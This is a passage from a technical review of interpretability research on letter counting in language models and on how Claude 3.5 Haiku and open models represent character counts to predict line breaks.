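This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on a thousand labelled words for each count, while the models got no examples. The probes may also benefit from word length, since a word needs to be fairly long to contain three of the same letter. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks and, unlike Sato and Sasano, did not match word lengths. Length accounted for about four points in the letter-presence probes and could easily account for more here. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 80% and guessing, but a baseline that predicts the count from word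 length would show how much it explains.

### Do the last layers suppress the right count?

Datta and colleagues go on to argue that components near the end of the network actively suppress the right answer. Their main evidence comes from the logit lens, which treats the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. At each layer they compute the gap

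*Δ<sub>p</sub>* = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

and attribute any widening to the component that caused it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B nearly all the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Datta and colleagues call such components a "negative circuit".

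These averages come from about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong, and that selection is a serious problem. The model's answer is the most likely token at the end, so on these prompts the final gap has to favour a wrong answer. If the gap is small in the early layers, where the model may not yet favour any number, it has to widen in a later layer. A model that never computed the count and always output "1" would produce the same pattern.

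The gap can also widen while the correct answer becomes more likely. Suppose one layer raises the probability of "1" from 0.05 to 0.40 and that of the correct "2" from 0.04 to 0.20. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.20, although "2" has become five times as likely. To show suppression, an experiment would have to find that the right count is the most likely answer at some layer and that its probability then falls. It should also include the prompts that the model got right. If Qwen's last layer pushes towards "1" just as strongly when the answer is 1, it has a general bias towards "1", and there may be no correct count for it to suppress.

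The activation patching gives weaker support. Patching any single attention head restored less than 5% of the preference for the right answer. These small effects were scattered over many layers, and none of the heads had an attention pattern that appeared to carry letter information to the answer. One head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which Datta and colleagues take as further evidence of suppression.

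That number needs some caution because of how they average. They weight each score by its own size:

Σ<sub>i</sub> |*s<sub>i</sub>*| *s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>i</sub> |*s<sub>i</sub>*|

This formula can make a rare effect look typical. If a head scores −0.5 in one case and 0 in nine others, the formula gives −0.5, while the ordinary mean is −0.05.

The patching also covers different cases from the logit lens, because it includes only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt. Since Qwen nearly always answers "1", the right count in most of these pairs was probably 1, which would mean the negative head works against "1". In the logit-lens results, the last layer's attention heads push towards "1", so the two findings may describe different mechanisms.

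A more direct test would be to remove the suspected components and see whether accuracy on the balanced prompts rises above a third. Datta and colleagues report no such test. Venkatesh's similar test on repeated words never produced a right answer in the 1B model. The evidence so far supports the more modest conclusion that the vectors contain information about letter counts and that the models give habitual answers instead of using it.

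Datta and colleagues also conclude that scale doesn't help, but the largest model they tested has 9 billion parameters. CharBench includes a task that requires counting the different letters in a string, where a model can't do well by answering "1". Answering with only a number, GPT-4o got 65.5% of these right and Mistral-7B got 30.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama's 405-billion-parameter model scored 44.8%, hardly better than the 43.1% of its 70-billion-parameter model.

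### Separate letters and written steps

If the tokeniser hides the letters, then showing them separately ought to help. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini with random strings of two letters, changing only the format of the string and whether the model wrote out its steps. They used 1,000 strings for each range of lengths. These are the results for counting a's in strings of a's and b's:

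| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces between letters | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter its own token | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Separating the letters improved direct answers on shorter strings but barely helped on longer ones. Writing out the steps helped only moderately on short plain strings and lowered accuracy on long ones. The large gains came from combining the two. This makes sense if the task has two parts, finding the letters and counting them. With a plain string, the model has to split tokens such as "abaa" into letters before counting them. If it answers directly, it has to finish the count in very few passes, even when the letters are separated.

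Models rarely see random strings, however, and the results for ordinary words are different. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the others between 27.2% and 60.8%. Separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas did not noticeably improve accuracy, and neither did forcing the tokeniser to give each letter its own token. GPT-4o came close to 100% when it reasoned in writing before answering.

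Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation doesn't cause the failures, which is a reasonable reading of their results, but *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that splitting words into letters can help. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to count the most common letter in words that are normally a single token, splitting the words raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. However, the same model kept only 79.4% of its usual performance across 20 general benchmarks when it received text one character at a time. So when splitting words makes no difference, as in Xu and Ma's test, the benefit of easier access to the letters and the harm from unfamiliar input may cancel out.

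Other studies compare words that tokenisers split in different ways. In CharBench, the number of tokens in a string barely correlated with whether models counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average). *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) tested eight models on 10,000 words and found that errors depended mainly on how many letters occurred more than once, not on the frequency of the word or its tokens. These results suggest that, for ordinary words, counting letters is harder for models than spelling. They can't rule out an effect of tokenisation itself, because it hides most of a word's letters whether the word is one token or two.

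Spelling the word out first avoids both difficulties. Common words seem easy for models to spell (Hiraoka and Inui report 94.4% for Llama 3), and once the letters are written out, each is a separate token that the model can reread. Fine-tuning can also help, but less reliably. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter-counting examples and raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. The training answers included written reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to count in one pass.

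### "Strawberry" and "blueberry"

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o counted the r's in 7,790 English words and often got them wrong, so the problem isn't limited to "strawberry". Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is a poor test of newer models, because the question became so well known that developers may have added it to their training data.

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, users reported that it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. A set of trials that month asked ten models to count letters in "strawberry" and "blueberry", with no other instructions. Each model was asked about "strawberry" 100 times, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash made mistakes. Each was asked about "blueberry" 274 times, and most were still always right, including some that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-5 Chat, the version without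 a separate reasoning stage, was wrong very often on "blueberry", although it made no mistakes on "strawberry".

Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. One user tried several ways of writing "blueberry", some of which split it into single letters, and GPT-5 still found three b's. The other models counted the b's correctly from tokenised text. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, for example, spelled out the word before giving a total.

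The trials are more than a year old and cover two words, so they are weak evidence of current models' error rates. They do show how much the order of the answer matters. GPT-5 Chat tended to state a total first and then list letters to match it, in one case inventing the spelling "blueberrby" to include a third b. In many of its correct answers, it first said three, then spelled the word out and corrected itself to two.

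## Characters in a line: how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break

Models often miscount the letters in a word, but they are good at wrapping text to a fixed width. Source code, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings often have a maximum line length, so the training data contains many examples. An earlier study sorted the skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters into clusters, and predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was among the top 400 clusters.

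Gurnee and colleagues worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. They took many kinds of prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones between words so that no line exceeded a fixed width. They did this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Because they had set the widths themselves, they knew the correct value of every count at every token.

### One line break, worked through

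The main example is a short text about engineers choosing a chemical element, with a limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third line so far ends with "atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum".

The third line already has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The rest of the sentence needs 10: a space, the eight letters of "aluminum" and a full stop. It doesn't fit, and Claude gives a line break a probability of 0.79. In a second version of the text, the atomic number is 50 and the answer is "tin", which needs only 5 characters with the space and full stop, and Claude continues on the same line.

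The text doesn't state the limit of 50. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. If the limit were 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit, so even perfect counting would leave some doubt about whether they fit.

At the token "called", the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

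### Why the first probes failed

Gurnee and colleagues started with probes and activation patching, partly to test how far they could get without sparse features. They give three reasons why they made little progress. They hadn't separated the current character count from the line width, so they trained probes on mixtures of the two. They didn't expect the model to store the line width only at the line breaks. And they used regression probes, which look for a single direction.

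They then used dictionary learning, which trains a second network to rewrite the model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. These directions are the sparse features, and the set for Claude had ten million of them. An attribution graph traces how features raised or lowered each other's activity on one prompt. In the aluminum example, features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line fed into features for the distance from the limit. These distance features, together with features for the planned word "aluminum", activated features that predict a line break.

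Dozens of features were active around line breaks, and Gurnee and colleagues could tell them apart only after running the model on their wrapped texts and plotting each feature's activity against the true counts. They then trained new probes for the right quantities at the right tokens, and these worked.

### Ten features and one curve

Ten features track the number of characters since the last line break, each active over a range of counts. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths narrow down the count further. At "called", where the count is 42, one active feature covers about 35 to 55 characters and another about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, so the features distinguish 10 from 15 better than 110 from 115.

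Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place. They also note that animals' sense of number gets less precise for larger numbers. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so the ranges don't seem to be an accident of the method. But some features mix the count with other information. Of three that cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at any line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

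A linear probe also predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985 after the model's second layer. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would mean a typical error of about five characters. A second kind of probe, which treated each count as a separate class, also had a typical error of five characters. That error is longer than an average token, and in the aluminum example a difference of two characters determines the answer, so the model needs a more precise estimate than these probes find after two layers. Probes on the next two layers responded to narrower ranges of counts.

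A linear probe can get a high R² even when the counts don't lie along a straight line. On a spiral staircase, you can work out which step you are on from your height alone, even though the steps go round in a circle. Similarly, the probe can read the one direction in which the count rises steadily and ignore the rest.

To find the shape of the count representation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens with the same count, giving 150 averages. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. A residual stream typically has thousands of dimensions, but six directions accounted for 95% of the variation between the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a single twisting curve, called a count manifold. It looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complicated way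 in the other three. The ten features lie along this curve, and combining neighbouring features reproduces the parts of the curve between them.

The 95% figure describes averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual tokens' vectors. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, point out that averages can lie on a neat curve even if the individual tokens are not close to it. The probes' error of about five characters suggests that individual tokens in Claude scatter around the curve.

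### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be the simplest way to store a count, but neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart for the model to tell 41 from 42 despite noise. With 150 counts in a row, the vector for 150 would then be far longer than the vector for 1, and transformers remove most of that difference when they rescale their vectors before each step of processing. The model could instead give every count its own direction, but that would use up 150 dimensions. It would also make 41 no more similar to 42 than to 120, so small errors would be as harmful as large ones.

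A circle is a compromise. It takes two dimensions, all the vectors have the same length and neighbours are similar, but 150 counts on one circle are crowded. Adding faster waves in further dimensions spreads them out. Suppose that the vector for count *i* is

*v<sub>i</sub>* = (cos *θi*, sin *θi*, cos 2*θi*, sin 2*θi*, cos 3*θi*, sin 3*θi*) / √3

with *θ* = 360°/150 = 2.4°. Every vector has length 1, and the similarity of two counts that are *d* apart is

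*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>i+d</sub>* = (cos *θd* + cos 2*θd* + cos 3*θd*) / 3

The table compares this curve with the plain circle. The numbers illustrate the principle and are not measurements from Claude.

| Difference between counts | Similarity on the circle | Similarity with three waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
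| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

Using three waves puts neighbouring counts about 2.2 times as far apart as on the circle, without making the vectors longer. In a three-dimensional plot, the faster waves look like ripples on the slow loop. However, similarity no longer falls steadily as the difference between counts grows. It drops below zero at a difference of 25, recovers by 50 and drops again. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and they found it in Claude's average vectors, in their probes and in the sparse features.

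They derived the same pattern by requiring each count's representation to resemble those of its near neighbours and be unrelated to the rest. Meeting this requirement exactly for 150 counts takes 150 dimensions. When they computed the best approximation in five dimensions, the ripples and the ringing appeared. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. Claude's curve is close to a sum of regular waves, which explain at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of principal components. But regular waves can't reproduce the way the ranges widen at higher counts.

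Rippled curves are optimal in Gurnee and colleagues' simplified problem, given the goal they assumed, but this doesn't show that Claude's curve ripples because space was limited. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a different explanation based on the statistics of text. For many series of words, such as years, how often two words occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the series. Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word embeddings trained on such data arrange the words in waves, with the slow waves strongest and the faster ones appearing as ripples. Each extra wave lets a linear probe read the position more precisely. The proof covers words, so it doesn't directly apply to Claude's line position, which is a running character count. Both explanations may be partly right,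 since the statistics could produce waves while the limited space determines how many the model keeps.

Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) argue in an earlier theoretical paper, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, that the similarity between two vectors can encode how far apart the values they represent are along the curve. This fits neighbouring counts well, but ringing complicates it for distant ones, because counts that are further apart can have more similar vectors.

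### How attention heads build the count

The model starts its character count from the length of each token, which the token's embedding encodes. The average embeddings for tokens of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a ripple in a third direction. After the embeddings, the outputs of attention heads affect the count about four times as much as those of the MLPs, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

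The heads use the last line break as a reference point, much as Shaffy and colleagues' small model uses its boundary symbol, so that averaging doesn't erase the count. At the start of a line, a head puts nearly all its attention on the line break. As the line grows, the head shifts attention to the most recent tokens, so the share left on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens the line has. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, then adjusts the result if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than usual.

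Gurnee and colleagues describe a first-layer head that attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line. During this stretch, its output favours character counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. Later, the head spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output favours a count of about 40, the total length of eight five-character tokens. Short tokens shift the output towards 10 to 35, and long ones shift it above 40. When attention is split between the line break and later tokens, the output blends the two cases.

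The invented head in the next table works in a similar way. Let *a* be the share of its attention on the line break and *m* the average length of the tokens it reads, which are the last eight at most. Its estimate is

15*a* + (1 − *a*)(40 + 8(*m* − 5))

The text is the opening of the Gettysburg Address again, this time on a line wide enough to hold all of it.

| Token | True count | Attention on line break (invented) | Average token length | Estimate |
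|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 100% | – | 15 |
| (space)seven | 20 | 100% | – | 15 |
| (space)years | 26 | 75% | 5.2 | 22 |
| (space)ago | 30 | 50% | 5.0 | 28 |
| (space)our | 34 | 25% | 4.9 | 33 |
| (space)fathers | 42 | 0% | 5.3 | 42 |
| (space)on | 59 | 0% | 5.6 | 45 |

This head estimates the count well from the fifth token to the eighth and badly elsewhere. Its estimate is 15 at each of the first four tokens, and it levels off after the eighth because the head never attends to more than eight tokens. A real head adds a vector to the residual stream that makes some counts more likely and others less likely, rather than outputting a single number.

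Claude combines several heads that shift attention away from the line break at different points, so that one is informative where another has levelled off. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The output of each first-layer head runs along an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. This is because a head can only average and linearly transform its inputs, so it can't produce much more curvature than they already have. The second-layer heads read both the first layer's estimate and the token lengths, and refine that estimate.

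Unlike a running tally, this way of counting also doesn't need another layer for each step. The heads all estimate the length of the line at once, from a few averages.

The model gets the line width in a similar way. At each line break, a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous one. The vector at that token then contains the width of the line that just ended, which the model can use at later tokens.

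### Boundary heads

At "called", the current vector contains a count of 42, and the vectors at the earlier line breaks contain line widths. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two.

The curves for the count and the width are barely aligned in the residual stream. A count vector and a width vector are most similar when the count equals the width, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. A boundary head transforms both curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly as long as the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such structure when they put the same vectors through a random head in the same layer.

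A clock face shows why one head can do this for every width. Put count *i* at the angle *θi* and width *k* at the angle *θk*, and let the head turn the count forward by *ε* steps. The attention score is then proportional to

cos(*θ*(*i* + *ε* − *k*))

The head responds most strongly when *k* − *i* = *ε*, whatever the line width. If *ε* is 8, its response peaks at 42 characters on a 50-character line and is equally strong at 92 on a 100-character line.

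This wouldn't work on a straight line, because the score would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which grows with both numbers. The product would be 2,100 for 42 characters on a 50-character line and 4,200 for 42 characters on a 100-character line, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 58.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) show in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* that a model can represent numbers on a curve and still make some comparisons along a straight line. They trained a one-layer transformer to report the largest number so far in a sequence. Its number vectors formed a curve, which they split into a straight part that rises with the number and a curved remainder. They then swapped each part separately between numbers. Swapping the straight part changed which number the model selected at 40% of the test positions, but changed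 how it identified the number at under 1%. Swapping the remainder changed the identification at 92% and the selection at under 3%.

This doesn't contradict the account of the boundary heads. Finding a maximum requires a score that grows with the number, whereas detecting the end of a line requires a score that peaks when two numbers are close. But it means that a curve inside a model doesn't prove that every computation uses the curve's full shape. Hindupur and colleagues also found that a ridge-regression probe with an R² of 0.981 pointed in a very different direction from the one their model used for comparison (cosine similarity 0.216). There could be a similar mismatch in Claude despite the R² of 0.985.

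The model needs more than one boundary head to tell how many characters are left. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs changes at a fairly even rate over the whole range. It forms a curve in two dimensions, which account for 92% of the variation. The count of characters so far needs six dimensions, but it covers a much larger range.

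After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that others must supply the missing curvature, and they found them. This successful prediction supports the geometric account better than a good fit to data they had already seen would. Several layers contain similar sets, usually of about three heads. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) later found three heads with much the same geometry in a Llama model (*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*).

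### Will the next word fit?

About a third of the way through the network, some features are active near the end of a line regardless of which word comes next. Later features take the next word into account. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature in the attribution graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the nearby line end and a feature for the planned word "aluminum". The feature makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the opposite and make a line break less likely when the next word just fits.

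To see how the model combines the two lengths, Gurnee and colleagues looked at vectors about 90% of the way through the network. They averaged them for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token, up to 15. The two quantities turned out to vary in nearly perpendicular directions. In a simplified version, with *r* characters remaining and a next word that needs *n*, the vector is

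*h* = *r u* + *n w*

where *u* and *w* are perpendicular and have length 1. A read-out along *u* − *w* then gives

(*u* − *w*) · *h* = *r* − *n*

Whether the next word fits depends on the number of characters left on the line minus the number the word needs. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" gives 8 − 10 = −2, so the line breaks, while "tin" gives 8 − 5 = 3, so the word fits. If the model represented both quantities along a single direction, it would have only their sum and couldn't distinguish 8 characters left and a 4-character word from 4 characters left and an 8-character word.

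Because the directions are perpendicular, one flat plane separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a plane from the averages in three dimensions and tested it on ordinary tokens. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, it ranked a randomly chosen token before a true line break above a randomly chosen token with no break after it.

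Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself. To build the averages, Gurnee and colleagues used the length of the token that actually came next, as if the model always predicted it correctly. Many words also have several tokens, so the length of the first token isn't enough to determine whether the whole word fits. Gurnee and colleagues say the model must have another mechanism for this, but they couldn't find it.

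Researchers also tested whether the model uses a more general method, shifting probability from every word that is too long for the line to the line break. They removed the line breaks from a prompt and compared the model's predictions with those for the wrapped version. Under this method, the short words should have kept about the same probabilities, but the two sets of predictions were quite different. Some of the late features do make all long tokens less likely near the end of a line, which is a sensible hedge in case the planned word is wrong.

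If a line ends with 8 characters to spare, the first word of the next line must have at least 8 letters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fitted. Claude has features for how early the previous line ended, and these could help it predict that word.

### Changing the count inside the model

The model could represent the count without using it, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the representation. First they removed the count's main directions from the vectors in one early layer, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count's directions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed them elsewhere. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected other tokens too.

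Next they replaced the count in the aluminum example. For each count *c* they had the average vector *μ<sub>c</sub>*, and they computed

*h*′ = *h* − *μ*<sub>42</sub> + *μ<sub>c</sub>*

at "called". They changed the token before it to match and did this in three neighbouring early layers. With a limit of 50, the correct answer changes when *c* is 40, because at 40 characters or fewer "aluminum" and its full stop fit. Replacing the count changed whether the model broke the line, and it was enough to change the vectors within the six dimensions of the curve. A similar replacement of the number of remaining characters, in its two dimensions, also changed the prediction.

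This is a stronger test than removing directions because it shows that the model responds to particular counts. But it covers only one prompt, and the comparison with random directions was part of the first experiment, not this one. An average vector for 30 characters may also contain other things typical of that position in a line, such as the number of tokens so far.

An experiment on another model suggests that line breaking depends on more than the curve. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its count vectors closer to a perfect helix, and its average line-break error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so most of the gain came from other changes.

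### Strings that disrupt the count

Some of the heads that measure line width are also used in code. Git, a program that tracks changes to files, marks each block of changes with a line that begins with "@@". In such a line it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the previous line break, and the heads attend to the "@@" instead.

Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that the same two characters, "@@", might disturb the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted them into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines. As they expected, some of the heads' attention moved to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They compare this to optical illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

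They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most made a line break somewhat less likely, but it remained the most likely next token. A few pairs, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", had a much larger effect, and most of these are common in code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more.

That correlation could have another explanation. Symbols from code might lead the model to treat the whole passage as code, which could change both the attention and the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, with "@@" inserted in one of them. The model chose based on the length of the text after the "@@", as if it had started counting there, regardless of the order of the options. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, because general confusion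 about the type of text wouldn't explain such a specific mistake.

### What remains unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or an average weighted toward recent lines. In the aluminum example, the longest line gives a limit of 49 and the average of the two lines gives 48, and "aluminum" doesn't fit within either. The two methods would give different answers in a text where one short line follows several full ones. The study doesn't cover documents whose width changes partway through.

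The paper didn't study how the model handles uncertainty in its own count or in the next word. If "tin" and "aluminum" were equally likely and only "tin" fit on the line, the model would have to weigh the two, but the plane described above takes only one length. The paper also leaves open special cases such as links and footnote commands, where the characters in the file differ from those a reader sees.

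The account is most complete for the early layers and the boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues relied on features for the planned word and have no geometric description of it. Their approach also took a lot of work and depended on quantities they could calculate exactly for every token. They have no general method for finding such curves when nobody knows in advance what the model is counting.

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same model, but they can look for the same structures in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a similar curve in several of them, usually in somewhat later layers.

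## Does the line-length finding hold elsewhere?

### Line breaking in open models

To look for Claude's counting curve in open models, T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line. It measured how often each model predicted a line break where the wrapped text had one. Some tokenisers merge a line break with neighbouring characters, so the team counted any token containing a line break. The team then fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict the number of characters since the last break, and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the average vector for each count.

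| Model | Breaks predicted | Probability of a break | Best layer | Probe R² | Variation in top three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 0.05–0.10 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | – | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.39 | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.55 | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% | – | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
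| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.58 | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

The ranges for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 cover several model sizes. Even the largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the training data explains the difference. This is plausible because a model can only learn to wrap text if it has seen wrapped text, but the team didn't train one model on both kinds of data to check.

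These accuracy figures cover only the places where a break belongs, so a model that broke lines too often would still score well. T-Tech does not report how often breaks appear where they don't belong. But even a model that counted perfectly would score below 100%, because whether a line has to break depends on the next word, which the model can only predict.

The probes were much less precise than those on Claude. If the counts are spread evenly over a 150-character line, an R² of 0.868 means a typical error of about 16 characters and 0.791 means about 20, compared with about five in Claude. Higher probe scores also didn't always go with better line-break prediction. The count was slightly easier to read in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, which predicted far more of the breaks. A line break depends on the line width and the next word as well as the count, so the larger model may handle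 those better. Gemma-3-4B had a low R², although every Gemma 3 model predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks. Gemma-3-4B may store the count in a form that a linear probe reads badly.

### How closely the geometry matches

In every model except GPT-2, the averages formed a smooth curve in the right order, and three directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation between them. Claude's curve needed six directions to reach 95% and still twisted in the last three. In the open models, the fourth to sixth directions were usually less regular, so T-Tech reproduced the main loop more clearly than the finer ripples.

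The team also found sparse features that are active over part of the line, as in Claude. One in Llama peaks at about 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B at about 69. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features in each model are spread across nearly the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often leave out their connection to position.

In the two directions with the most variation, the curves for Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B complete a turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. This match is weak evidence that the models have a cycle of that length, because PCA tends to produce waves about as long as the range of the data when neighbouring points resemble each other. Even GPT-2 has a fitted period of 177. Todd and colleagues also found that Llama's curve doesn't begin a second turn on longer lines. They fitted a helix with a period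 of 155 to the vectors of individual tokens. The R² was 0.69 for counts of 20 to 150, but only 0.18 when they included counts up to 300.

Another problem is that T-Tech used a single line width. If every line has a limit of 150 characters, the number of characters so far and the number left always add up to 150, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two counts in Claude because they varied the width. T-Tech's results show that open models represent their position in a line, but not which of the two counts the probes detect.

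T-Tech didn't test how attention heads build the count, how the model compares the count with the line width, or how the model determines whether the next word fits. The team also didn't change the count inside a model, and it describes its probe results as correlational.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested part of the missing mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), followed by a third that it had to end. Then they replaced the vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Llama therefore seems to store the length of a string where the string ends, much as Claude stores the width of a line at the line break.

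### When the curve forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text. The model suddenly became accurate at the same time as an ordered curve of character counts appeared in its vectors. Removing the directions that contain the count had no effect early in training. As the curve approached its final shape, removing them increasingly harmed the model's predictions and made it less likely to predict a line break.

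Removing the directions unsurprisingly had no effect early in training, when the model couldn't yet predict line breaks. The damage grew as the curve formed, which is more informative because it suggests that the model came to depend on those directions. The experiment doesn't show that the curved shape itself helps, since removing the directions deletes the count whatever its shape. The model's task is also simpler than Claude's, because with only one line width it never has to infer the limit from earlier lines.

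Chaudhari links the sudden transition to a saddle point, where the training loss is nearly flat but still falls in some direction. A model can stay near such a point for a long time before the loss falls further. During the transition, the updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and a direction in which the loss curves downwards appeared briefly. Both are typical of a model leaving a saddle point. Training from smaller initial weights took longer to reach the transition.

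### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in four other tasks, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The models read nested brackets, Python code, tables and ordinary text containing numbers. For the numbers in text, the value studied was magnitude, meaning the power of ten, so 4,000 has a magnitude of 3. They averaged the vectors for each value, then counted how many PCA directions were needed to cover 90% of the variation between the averages.

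| Quantity | Range | Probe score on test data | Directions for 90% of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–99.6% | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 94–95% | 2–3 in most cases |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Magnitude of a number | 0–8 | R² 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

They conclude that a clean one-dimensional curve appears when the model can compute the value from the token itself, as they think it can for bracket depth and table columns. Indentation and table rows require information from several positions and take up more dimensions. Magnitude depends on the meaning of the text, and its averages showed no clear order.

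Line length belongs with indentation and table rows in this scheme, because the model has to add up the lengths of many tokens. Its representation spreads over several directions, three of which cover 93.9% of the variation in Gemma-2-9B, which T-Tech also tested. But the averages for successive lengths lie in order along a smooth curve, so a count gathered across positions can have an orderly geometry even if it isn't confined to one direction.

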